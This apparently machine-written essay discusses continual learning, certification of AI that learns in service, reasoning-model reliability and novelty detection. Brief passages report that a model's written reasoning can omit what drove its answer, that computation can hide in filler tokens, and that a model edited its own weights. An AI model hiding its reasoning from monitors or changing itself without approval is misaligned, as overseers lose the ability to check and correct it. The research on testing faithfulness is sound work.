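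$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = 2(w_1 + 1), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = 0$$

Training therefore lowers $w_1$ to −1 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The loaded truck now gets a correction of −1 + 1 = 0 instead of the 2 it needs, so it brakes too gently. Nobody intended this change, and a test with empty trucks would not reveal it.

Weights of −1 and 3 would have solved both tasks. Training did not find them because the second task contains no information about $w_2$, and the first task's data was no longer in use. Tasks in a large network share its billions of weights in the same way.

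### Why a network can lose the ability to learn

A network that avoids forgetting may still become worse at learning, a decline known as loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured this decline by training networks on a long series of picture-sorting tasks, each with two new categories, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no intermediate layers.

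Part of the explanation is units that stop responding. A typical unit in a network computes

$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

If training changes $w$ and $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. A small change in its weights then doesn't affect the error, so the slope is zero and training stops changing them. As more units go dormant, fewer remain to learn the next task. Weights also tend to grow, which makes the network harder to change.

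The loss can occur even when the environment stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. It improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed at every attempt.

Two remedies, penalizing large weights and continual backpropagation, worked well. Continual backpropagation regularly resets a small share of the least-used units to random values. This would make it awkward to certify, because the system would keep changing itself at random in service, even if each change is small.

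These experiments used networks trained from scratch, and the team considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Pretrained models may hold up better, but more recent tests rarely run long enough to show whether they do.

### Replay, protection and growth

Researchers mostly fight forgetting in one of three ways, and the truck can illustrate them all.

Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. If the computer still occasionally trains on loaded trucks while it learns about empty ones, the error on the loaded trucks pushes $w_2$ up as $w_1$ falls, and training settles on $w_1 = -1$ and $w_2 = 3$.

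Parameter protection keeps no old data. It penalizes changes to weights that mattered before. A well-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimizes

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of a weight, $F_i$ estimates its importance to the old task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the truck, both weights are equally important. With $\lambda F_i/2 = 1$, training stops at $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, which is wrong by 1 on both tasks. The method scores each weight separately, so it can't discover that raising one would make up for lowering the other.

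Modular growth freezes the old weights and adds new ones for each task. The truck would have one pair of weights for loaded trips and another for empty ones. It would lose nothing it had learned, but it would need a way to choose the right pair, and the system would grow with every task.

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on real robot arms. A pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements learned five one-arm tasks in the order shown below, from 500 demonstrations each. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps.

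| Task | Trained on this task only | In sequence, no replay | In sequence, with replay | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 | 92 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 | 82.6 |

The robot could do only its latest task well without replay, but with it the robot retained every task and folded towels far better than a robot trained only on towels. The store held about 100 old demonstrations, and one training step in five used them. Zhu and colleagues stress that replay beat training on all the tasks at once with the same amount of computation, but nearly all of that advantage comes from the button task.

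Their harder test alternated between one-arm and two-arm tasks, ten in all. With the replay setting that had worked before, two-arm skills decayed badly. The team fixed this by replaying more often and choosing two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm ones. Earlier tasks then lost only 2.7 points on average. Engineers in a laboratory can notice such a failure and adjust the replay settings, but a robot learning alone in service would need to do that itself, which is roughly the job Dupoux and colleagues give to System M.

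Parameter protection did much worse than replay in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a study of simulated robots. For one model, success on earlier tasks fell by 70 percentage points without protection and by 61 with it, while replay eliminated the loss. The "resistance" in the title therefore depends on replay. Zhu and colleagues criticize such simulated tests because the tasks resemble each other, may overlap with the pretraining data and let information about later tasks leak into earlier training. In the simulations, a few steps of retraining quickly restored skills that seemed lost, but this won't help a robot that needs a skill before anyone notices it is missing.

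Language models have the same problem, but replay is harder for them because their original training data is so large. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model a bank of a million memory slots. For each new fact, they updated only the few hundred slots that the fact used heavily and ordinary text rarely used. After the model had learned 1,000 facts, its score on other questions was 11% lower. The drop was 89% when they updated the whole model and 71% with a popular method that trains small added modules. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports minimal forgetting with this approach. Still, 11% is a large loss for 1,000 facts. If every further 1,000 facts lowered the remaining score by 11%, the model would have 56% of its original score after 5,000 facts.

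*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a model as its own teacher. The teacher is given a question and an expert's answer. The student, which is the same model, is given only the question and writes its own answer, and training moves it towards what the teacher would have written. Because the student trains on its own answers, its behaviour drifts less than if it copied the expert's words. It learned three skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. On questions about natural disasters that happened after its original training, it got 89% completely right, compared with 80% for ordinary training. The method takes about four times as long, works poorly in small models and still causes some forgetting.

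*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) covers 25 product configurations introduced at Bosch over five years. The factory couldn't keep all its old sensor data, so a model had to learn each new configuration without losing what it had learned from earlier ones. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as retraining only on new data or using a separate model for each configuration. However, maintenance forecasts don't control anything, and staff can ignore bad ones.

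Neural networks can now learn one task after another, at least in short sequences that engineers supervise. Evidence about systems that learn for years without that supervision is still missing.

### Adapting without retraining

A frozen model can adapt in other ways. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three places where a system can keep what it has learned: its parameters, an external memory and the context window, which is the text or other input that the model can process at once. The more durable places take more resources to update, with the context at the low end and the parameters at the high end.

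In-context learning uses only the context window. An air traffic controller could type a new minimum distance into a language model's instructions, and the model could follow it immediately, but only until the session ended. Even before then, the model may overlook a detail in the middle of a long input. Once the window is full, the system must drop or summarize older material. A summary can keep a decision but lose the reason for it, and Hou and colleagues note that a system may then undo an improvement without anyone noticing.

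A system with external memory writes notes or records to a store and retrieves the relevant ones in later sessions. Anything it does not write down is lost when the session ends. External memory works very well for facts. In the test by Shenfeld and colleagues, a model that always received the right article answered 91% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the model that had learned the facts. But a real system has to find the right note, and a note is of little use for a skill such as folding a towel, which is hard to put into words.

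Test-time training updates some of a model's parameters while it is in use. In one version, the model stores information from a long document in temporary weights as it reads. The system loses this information if it resets the weights afterwards, but keeping them leaves a risk that the model will forget what it learned earlier.

These methods cover more of the need than "essentially nothing" suggests. They also complicate the idea of a frozen model. A system's output depends on its parameters $\theta$, its memory $m$ and the current input $x$:

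$$y = f(\theta, m, x)$$

Freezing fixes only the parameters, $\theta$. If $m$ grows every day, the system can behave differently next month with the same $\theta$. A regulator who checked only $\theta$ would miss this.

### What the rules allow

Aviation is the strictest. The FAA separates learned AI, which engineers can test in its final form, from learning AI, which they can't.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set the same limit in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers only models that are frozen at approval. Its method, learning assurance, assumes a finished model at every step and replaces the usual check of hand-written code with checks on the whole training process. The applicant specifies the operating conditions, shows that the data represents them, trains the model and verifies it on separate data. After converting the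 model to run on the aircraft's computer, the applicant verifies it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour.

Rules for medical devices allow more change. Since 2022, US law has let the maker of a device submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to FDA guidance finalized in 2024 and reissued in 2025, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will carry out and test them, and assesses their risks. The maker of a pneumonia detector might plan to retrain it for two new types of scanner and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more cases than the old one. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The changes may be automatic or differ between hospitals if the plan says so.

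The EU's AI Act (2024) follows a similar principle. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check required before sale. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that its maker determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act also requires makers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort its later inputs. For example, a sepsis alarm may prompt early treatment that prevents the illness. A system that learned from this outcome would treat the alarm as false and might not raise one for the next similar patient.

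The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Aircraft and cars remain mostly under their own approval laws.

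Regulators allow some learning after approval, but only where the maker can describe the change beforehand, such as retraining the system for two specific scanners. People who argue for human-like AI want systems that also learn from events nobody foresaw, and a maker can't describe in advance what a system should learn from those.

### Evidence about a moving target

This conflict doesn't come from excessive caution. A test result describes the version that engineers tested, and forgetting can damage any function, including ones that have nothing to do with the update. Hou and colleagues cite research in which training language models on new tasks weakened their safety training as well as their general abilities. An engineer therefore has to retest everything after each update. If a system learns $K$ functions one at a time, the number of function tests is

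$$1 + 2 + \dots + K = \frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

A system that learns ten functions one at a time, and is retested after each one on every function learned so far, needs 55 tests, compared with ten for a system that learns them all before approval. If 1,000 vehicles each learn from their own roads, testers have 1,000 different systems to test within a day. Each change also resets, at least in part, any record of failure-free operation.

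A system could run some of these tests itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model edited its own weights and tested each edit on practice maths problems. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether gains would accumulate or interfere with one another. The researchers want a person to approve every self-made version.

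How much the conflict matters depends on how quickly a job requires learning. Retraining would hardly help during a four-minute emergency, since there is no time to collect examples. The system has to reason from what it has already learned and its current inputs. A change that lasts for months, such as a new scanner, leaves time for an approved update. A typed instruction or an entry in memory can handle many changes that last hours or days, such as a crane near a runway. The case for learning in service is strongest where conditions differ in so many places that a central team can't keep up, as with sepsis alarms in hundreds of hospitals. Even there, each hospital could test its own version before switching it on.

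### Relicensing people

Defenders of learning in service can reply that regulators already license pilots, whose brains change with every flight, and could license a machine on the same terms. Pilots don't need a new licence after each flight. Examiners test a sample of their skills, let them go on learning and check them again in a simulator at regular intervals.

The comparison fails first over how the two forget. People's skills usually fade gradually and through disuse, as Bainbridge observed of operators who only watch. A pilot who learns a new arrival procedure doesn't forget how to brake that afternoon. The robot arm went from hanging cups almost perfectly to not managing it at all, and it did so because it had been learning. Periodic checks suit slow decline much better than sudden loss. (A frozen network has the opposite advantage, since its skills don't fade however long they go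 unused.)

A mistake in an update sent to a whole fleet reaches every vehicle, whereas a pilot's bad habit puts one aircraft at risk at a time, and a colleague in the next seat may notice it. Waymo, for example, sent its whole fleet an update to change how its cars behave around school buses. Letting vehicles learn separately avoids the shared mistake, but then engineers can learn little about the rest of the fleet by testing one vehicle.

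In other respects, machines are easier to recheck than people. Engineers can run a new version through thousands of simulated emergencies overnight, or let it make decisions in the background while the approved version stays in control. They can also restore an earlier version exactly, which is impossible with a pilot. A regulator could require every learning system to keep its last approved version and return to it after failing any of a fixed set of tests. That would limit the damage from forgetting, but only for skills the tests cover.

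## Do current models reason well enough to be relied on?

Cummings wrote in 2021 that machine learning works only from the bottom up. If that were true, it could not handle an emergency that left no time for learning. Her claim fairly described many vision systems, but it is out of date as a general statement. A current language model, told that a red fragment shows through the leaves at a junction, can write that stop signs are red and stand at junctions, and conclude that the car should stop. This is top-down reasoning, but showing that a model will do it every time is much harder.

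### How reasoning models work

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) count OpenAI's 2024 model o1 as the first.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with limited computation for each. If it has to answer immediately, it gets a single round of computation, however hard the problem is. Writing out steps first lets the model build on its own results, because each step becomes part of the input for the next. Kempt and Lavie cite a proof that networks of this type can solve more kinds of problems with written steps than without them.

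Developers usually begin the training with worked solutions written by people, which teach the model the format. Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning afterwards. In one version, people rank the model's solutions. In another, a program checks them, which is possible in mathematics and coding. Suppose the model writes solution $r$ to problem $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(r \mid x)$, and the checker gives a reward $R$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises the expected reward by following its slope:

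$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\big]$$

If the model writes eight solutions and two reach the right answer, training makes those two more likely. A solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step gets the same reward, unless the checker also examines the steps. A checker is also much harder to write for a decision such as landing a plane on the Hudson than for a sum.

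The third ingredient is extra computation when the model is used. The model can write a longer solution, or write several and pick one, and both take time.

### Errors over many steps

A model that can solve hard problems may still fail often on easy ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, solves over 80% of problems from high-school competitions. But in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) found that it solved fewer than 60% of pairs of grade-school problems when the second problem needed the answer to the first.

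Occasional errors matter more as a task gets longer. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent and one error ruins the task, then a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. A model that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 50-step task 61% of the time. A model that gets 99.99% right would complete it 99.5% of the time. An exam of 100 questions would hardly distinguish the two models, yet the first would fail the 50-step task about 80 times as often.

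For the same reason, a model may be dependable only on tasks much shorter than the longest ones it completes half the time. Suppose a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate and completes half of all tasks that take an hour. It would complete 80% of tasks that take 19 minutes, 99% of tasks that take 52 seconds, and 99.99% of tasks that take half a second. Real errors don't come at a constant rate, and a model that detects and corrects its mistakes will do better than these figures suggest.

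Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried to eliminate such errors when models solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $D$ disks takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves. Leading models could usually solve it with five or six disks, which take at least 31 and 63 moves, but almost never with more.

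The team's system, MAKER, requests one move at a time and keeps sampling answers until one is $k$ votes ahead. It also throws away badly formatted answers, because a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have got the move wrong too. If the right move has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, the vote selects the right move with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

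With $p = 0.99$, requiring a lead of two votes raises accuracy per move from 99% to 99.99% and takes only about two answers per move on average. A lead of four reduces errors to about one in 100 million. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which took over a million moves, without an error, and relatively small models without long reasoning were good enough.

Voting doesn't help if a model keeps making the same mistake. If it gives the right move only 40% of the time because it has misread the situation, requiring the winning move to lead by four votes lowers the chance of choosing the right one to about 16%. The researchers also decided in advance what counted as a step. Engineers can do the same for a checklist, but not for an emergency they didn't foresee.

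### Right on every valid input

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, trace unreliable reasoning to the goal of training. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss small over inputs like those in the training data. They want researchers to aim for exact learning, which means being right on every valid input. If $\ell(x,\theta)$ is the loss on input $x$, the two goals are to minimize

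$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[\ell(x,\theta)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_{x}\, \ell(x,\theta)$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the training inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a single error among a billion inputs barely affects the first quantity, but it raises the second from 0 to 1.

György and colleagues' main example fits air traffic control well. Suppose a network has to learn from examples whether the distance between two aircraft is at least the required minimum, with both numbers written in 32 binary digits. The rules "at least" and "more than" disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens for one random pair in 4.3 billion. The paper proves that any learner given fewer than about 2.1 billion random examples has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify one of these two rules, even though its test score would be almost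 perfect.

A learner needs far fewer examples if they are well chosen. One simple type, which draws the boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides, could determine the rule exactly from 130. But someone who already knows the rule has to choose them, and György and colleagues expect a neural network to learn very little from so few. They also cite a network that began with an exact solution to a logic problem and lost it through ordinary training on that problem.

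Training a model on written reasoning steps can make it more accurate on unfamiliar problems, but not perfectly accurate. György and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles generated in one way and tested it on puzzles generated in another. When the training data included written reasoning, the model's accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles was 0.999, far higher than without it.

Wording can also affect a model's answers when it makes no difference to the logic. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, on 256 forms of syllogism, the classic two-premise argument about "all", "some" and "no". GPT-5 judged every form correctly when long random symbols replaced the terms, but made mistakes when the terms were ordinary words, odd compounds or single letters. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) argues that no amount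 of data would make such systems as rigorous as formal logic. Its evidence includes the PaLM 2 models, the best of which reached about 75%, but the mistakes of particular models can't establish a limit on all later ones.

Exactness is the wrong standard for much critical work. György and colleagues accept that exactness is impossible where only data defines the right answer, as in recognizing images, so it can't apply to the half-hidden stop sign. Engineers also accept very small risks of catastrophe, including in aircraft, whereas György and colleagues argue that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable if the result could be catastrophic. And no human controller is right on every input, so exact learning would make machines less like people.

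Where exactness makes sense, training a network on the individual steps of a procedure is one promising way to get closer to it. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to work on a grid of symbols one cell at a time, as a child does sums on squared paper. The networks learned from records of what an expert program read and wrote, and where it moved next. After training on 25 records of binary addition with numbers of at most three digits, a network correctly added 5,000-digit numbers. The team then extracted explicit rules from the trained network and proved that they work for numbers of any length. The proof for the network itself still requires assumptions that the team could only check by experiment. The researchers had also written the expert program themselves, so this is exact recovery of a known method.

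The other approach lets the learned part make mistakes and checks what it produces. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) describes how a language model proposes a proof or a program and a deductive verifier checks it. The verifier rejects bad proposals, so they only waste time. György and colleagues agree that this works when a problem arrives in symbols, as in chess. If it arrives as speech or sensor data, a learned component first has to translate it, and if the translation is wrong, the verifier can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. They cite a translator of mathematical statements that was right 76% of the time on familiar kinds of material and 46% of the time on unfamiliar kinds.

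### New combinations of familiar parts

Many surprises are familiar things in an unfamiliar combination. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle such combinations. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a simple example: a model that has learned "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" should also be able to follow "jump twice and turn left".

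Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the architecture of current models keeps them from reliably recombining what they have learned, so more data and larger models won't fix the problem. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Engineers can train a network to handle both sentences, but its design doesn't guarantee that a network that learns one can handle the other. Eponon and colleagues therefore regard written reasoning steps as a patch. They compare these steps to the extra assumption Ptolemy needed to explain why Mercury and Venus stay near the Sun in the sky, which a model with the planets circling the Sun explains without any added assumption.

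Their alternative design separates reasoning, purpose and memory, but they report no tests of it. Their argument also offers little support to people who want human-like AI, because they blame the weakness on theories of human and animal learning that AI researchers borrowed. Reinforcement learning researchers, for example, adopted the behaviourists' lack of interest in what happens inside the learner.

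Eponon and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They say that specialized mathematical models "cannot chain two elementary grade-school operations", and cite Hosseini and colleagues, who built 1,200 chained pairs of problems. A model that solves 90% of each kind of problem on its own should solve about 81% of the pairs. Most models solved fewer pairs than their separate scores predicted, often because they overlooked a detail in the second problem after solving the first. But the shortfall was much smaller in the leading models. Within four families of models, the cheaper model's shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive model's. A limit built into the architecture should not vary so much between models of broadly similar design. Eponon and colleagues also rely on a 2018 test of recurrent networks, which have an older design than today's language models.

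Later experiments suggest that models can learn to combine skills, but mostly by practising combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem required both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers trained models on problems joined in pairs and tested them on problems joined in threes. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on single problems. A model with 30 billion parameters reached 78%, compared with 58%.

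In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model combine skills into longer chains only if earlier training had included some chains of two skills. Without these, it brought no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also concludes that models need to see skills combined in training, and reports that simple combinations sometimes help more than complex ones.

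Reinforcement learning gives models an uneven ability to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, models could handle more numbers and unfamiliar forms of expression, but they remained weak on expressions nested on the right, such as $a - (b \times (c - d))$. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on basic skills helped little when a harder task also required an operation the model had not been trained on.

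*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models can solve every intermediate step of a problem separately but fail the whole problem, even when given the plan and the intermediate answers. This happened in 33% to 48% of problem families, depending on the model. It is the most worrying result for anyone who tests components separately. The models included DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, which are not the strongest available, so the best current models may do better.

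A critical system with 100 known faults and conditions has 4,950 possible pairs of them and 161,700 possible groups of three. If practice on pairs carries over to groups of three, engineers can prepare a model for far more situations than they could write down. But an accuracy of 78% is far too low to rely on, and the benefit shrinks if a situation contains something the model has never practised. Eponon and colleagues assume that important future problems will require systematic recombination, which they call "an empirical bet", and people who want machines to handle unforeseen situations have to make a similar bet.

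### Imitated reasoning and the question nobody asked

Kempt and Lavie take nearly the opposite view. They define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through one's own intellectual capacity. They count a model as reasoning if it imitates how people think through a problem, corrects itself and gets the answer, even without understanding. People also use methods they don't fully grasp. Kempt and Lavie prefer to ask whether a model's reasoning is "human-level" rather than "human-like", which comes close to the performance reading.

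They describe current models' reasoning as brittle and lacking in common sense, and warn that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They therefore expect failures similar to those Eponon and colleagues predict, but only Eponon and colleagues think a new architecture is needed to prevent them.

Kempt and Lavie cite *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models sometimes reason better than the median person. In the experiment, each player, a person or a model, tried to persuade a simple program to choose one of three proposals. The player could reveal only true facts, and had to reveal some while holding others back. The experiment also tests causal reasoning, since the player has to predict how revealing a fact will change the program's choice.

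When players could see the program's information and preferences, o1-preview won 78% of its games, while the 124 human participants won 22% of theirs. When players had to find these out by asking, people won 29% and o1-preview won about 18%, which was not reliably better than the 10% the team allowed for luck. The experiment therefore supports Kempt and Lavie only for cases where the model already has all the relevant facts.

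Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal model of how beliefs and wishes lead to choices. Part of the explanation may simply be that people more often asked about everything the program knew and wanted. They did so in about 40% of games, while no language model did so in more than 23%. Telling the models to ask first might have closed some of the gap. People did not do very well either, since some of them never won. Also, o1-preview dates from 2024.

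An air traffic controller who hears a hesitant reply from a pilot has to ask the right question before planning. A model that plans well from complete information could still fail to ask it, and a test that supplies all the facts would not reveal this weakness.

### Written steps as evidence

Written reasoning appeals to safety engineers because people can read it. Kempt and Lavie suggest that a second model could check the steps as they appear and catch an error before the system acts. Written reasoning would also make it easier to meet Bieger and Thórisson's requirement that people can trace a decision. Both uses depend on the text reflecting what produced the answer.

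A model doesn't always have to write out its reasoning to solve a problem. Kempt and Lavie describe an experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which a model solved certain tasks with meaningless filler tokens in place of written steps, but failed when it had neither. The useful calculation took place inside the network, so it left no readable record. Kempt and Lavie also report that reasoning models sometimes develop shortcuts that people can't understand. An accident investigator therefore couldn't assume that a model's written reasoning was complete, though these findings don't show that ordinary written reasoning is false.

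Engineers can test whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer by changing one step and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same however badly they damage the step, the step probably had little influence. They can also plant a misleading hint, for example that a senior doctor suspects pneumonia, and compare the answers with and without it. If the hint changes the diagnosis but the written reasoning never mentions the doctor, the reasoning has omitted something that affected the answer. A model would have to pass many such tests, on the kinds of cases it will handle in service, before anyone could treat its explanations as evidence.

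Writing, voting and checking also take time. A hospital planning tomorrow's operations can wait a minute for a better answer. But a model that writes 100 tokens a second and needs 500 to decide what to do takes five seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in that time, so something faster has to control the brakes.

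## What happens when a system meets a situation it was not prepared for?

A system must notice that a situation is unfamiliar before careful reasoning can help. It then has to work out what has changed, avoid doing harm while it is still unsure, and adapt. It can fail at any one of these and still do the others well.

- *Noticing.* The software of the Malaysia Airlines 777 near Perth treated readings from a faulty sensor as good ones.
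- *Working out what changed.* The crew of Air France 447 knew at once that something was wrong, but never recognized that the aircraft had stalled.
- *Acting safely meanwhile.* The driverless shuttle in Las Vegas stayed where it was. That is usually safe, but not when a truck is backing towards it.
- *Adapting.* A network that has learned to keep aircraft 3 miles apart can't switch to 5 miles until engineers retrain it, even if everyone knows about the new rule and controllers are spacing the aircraft by hand.

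How much each failure matters depends on the job. A car on a quiet street can pull over, so noticing the problem and stopping will prevent most of the harm, even if the car never works out what it saw. (Stopping causes its own problems when many cars do it at once, as in San Francisco during a blackout.) An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so its crew may have to get all four right.

### Why new cases keep coming

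Engineers can estimate how often a system will meet something new from the data they already have. Suppose they sort a million encounters on the road into kinds, and 200 of those kinds turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind at about

$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{200}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.02\%$$

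where $N$ is the number of encounters and $N_1$ the number of kinds seen once. To see why, take one encounter out of the million at random and check whether the rest include another of its kind. They don't only if it was one of the 200. The next encounter on the road stands in almost the same relation to the collection as the one taken out.

The algebra confirms this. If kind $k$ occurs with probability $p_k$, the expected share of unseen kinds and the expected value of the estimate are

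$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^N \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{N-1}$$

which hardly differ when $N$ is large.

At a rate of 0.02%, a fleet with ten million encounters a day would meet about 2,000 cases a day of kinds missing from the collection. Collecting more data lowers this rate slowly if there are many rare kinds. For example, a kind that occurs once in ten million encounters has a 90% chance of being absent from a collection of one million, yet the fleet meets it about once a day. If the engineers collected ten times as much data, or ten million encounters, and found 1,000 kinds that occurred once, the estimate would only halve, to 0.01%.

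This estimate quantifies Cummings's objection to relying on data collection, but it won't always support her. If only two kinds of encounter had appeared exactly once, the fleet would meet about 20 new cases a day, and most of those might be harmless, such as a cyclist in a dinosaur costume. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort encounters into kinds, and it assumes that future encounters come from the same source as the recorded ones. When a new type of scooter goes on sale or the fleet moves to another city, the true rate of new cases will be higher. As the bound on error in a new place showed, a developer can say little in advance about how much performance will suffer.

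### Detecting an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector tries to flag inputs unlike the training data. It gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest version uses the classifier's own confidence and flags an input $x$ if

$$\max_y p_\theta(y \mid x) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. This fails whenever the network is confident about something it has never seen, as the pneumonia model in the two-hospital example was about half of the patients at the new hospital.

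Another method compares the values in one of the network's late layers, $z(x)$, with the average values $\mu_y$ for each known label, and flags the input if even the nearest average is far away:

$$\min_y \lVert z(x) - \mu_y \rVert > \tau$$

This can detect an object that resembles none of the known ones. But training shapes those late layers to distinguish the known labels, so they may discard the feature that makes an object new.

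Setting the threshold is harder than it looks. Suppose that scores for familiar and novel inputs follow two bell curves of the same width, far enough apart that the detector catches 95% of novel inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. Its AUC is 0.99, which would look excellent in a published comparison. But in the fleet with 2,000 novel encounters among ten million, the detector catches 1,900 and raises about 500,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 264 is real. If engineers raise the threshold until one familiar input in 10,000 sets it off, false alarms drop to about 1,000 a day, but the detector misses two-thirds of the novel cases.

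The response to an alarm therefore has to fit its reliability. If caution costs $C$ and prevents harm $H$ when the alarm is real, caution is worthwhile when

$$qH > C$$

where $q$ is the share of alarms that are real. With one real alarm in 264, a car could reasonably ease off the accelerator each time. Braking hard on a motorway would cause more accidents than it prevented, unless the danger avoided were at least 264 times as great as the danger of braking.

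Detectors do best when the new input looks nothing like the training data, such as a house number shown to an animal classifier. They do much worse when a new kind of object resembles a known one, so current benchmarks often test the two cases separately. The second case is probably more relevant to critical systems, since a motorcycle lying on its side shares most of its features with an upright one. Some novelty, such as the Las Vegas truck driver's expectation that the shuttle would back up, isn't visible in any single picture.

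A change that affects many cases is easier to notice, such as the rise from 18.5% to 50% in how often the pneumonia model's two cues disagree. If staff raise an alarm when the cues disagree on at least 8 of 20 patients, they detect the change at the new hospital 87% of the time, with a 2% risk of a false alarm at the old one, but they have already treated those 20 patients by then.

### Changing the rules without warning

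In SAIL-ON, a programme announced in 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA tested whether AI agents could both notice an unexpected change and adapt to it. Research teams built agents for settings such as Monopoly and a simulated pole balanced on a cart. Partway through a series of games, evaluators changed something without telling the agent, such as the properties of an object or one of the rules. They measured how soon the agent reported a change, how often it reported one that hadn't happened, and how well it performed after the change. Detection and performance have to be measured separately because an agent can report a change correctly and keep losing, or recover without reporting it.

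One planning agent that balanced the pole compared each movement with its model's prediction. When they differed, it searched for a change to the model, such as a different strength of gravity, that would explain the mismatch. It could recover quickly from changes of this type, and people could read which change it had inferred. But its designers had chosen which quantities it could adjust, so they had prepared it for this type of change, even if they hadn't anticipated the particular one.

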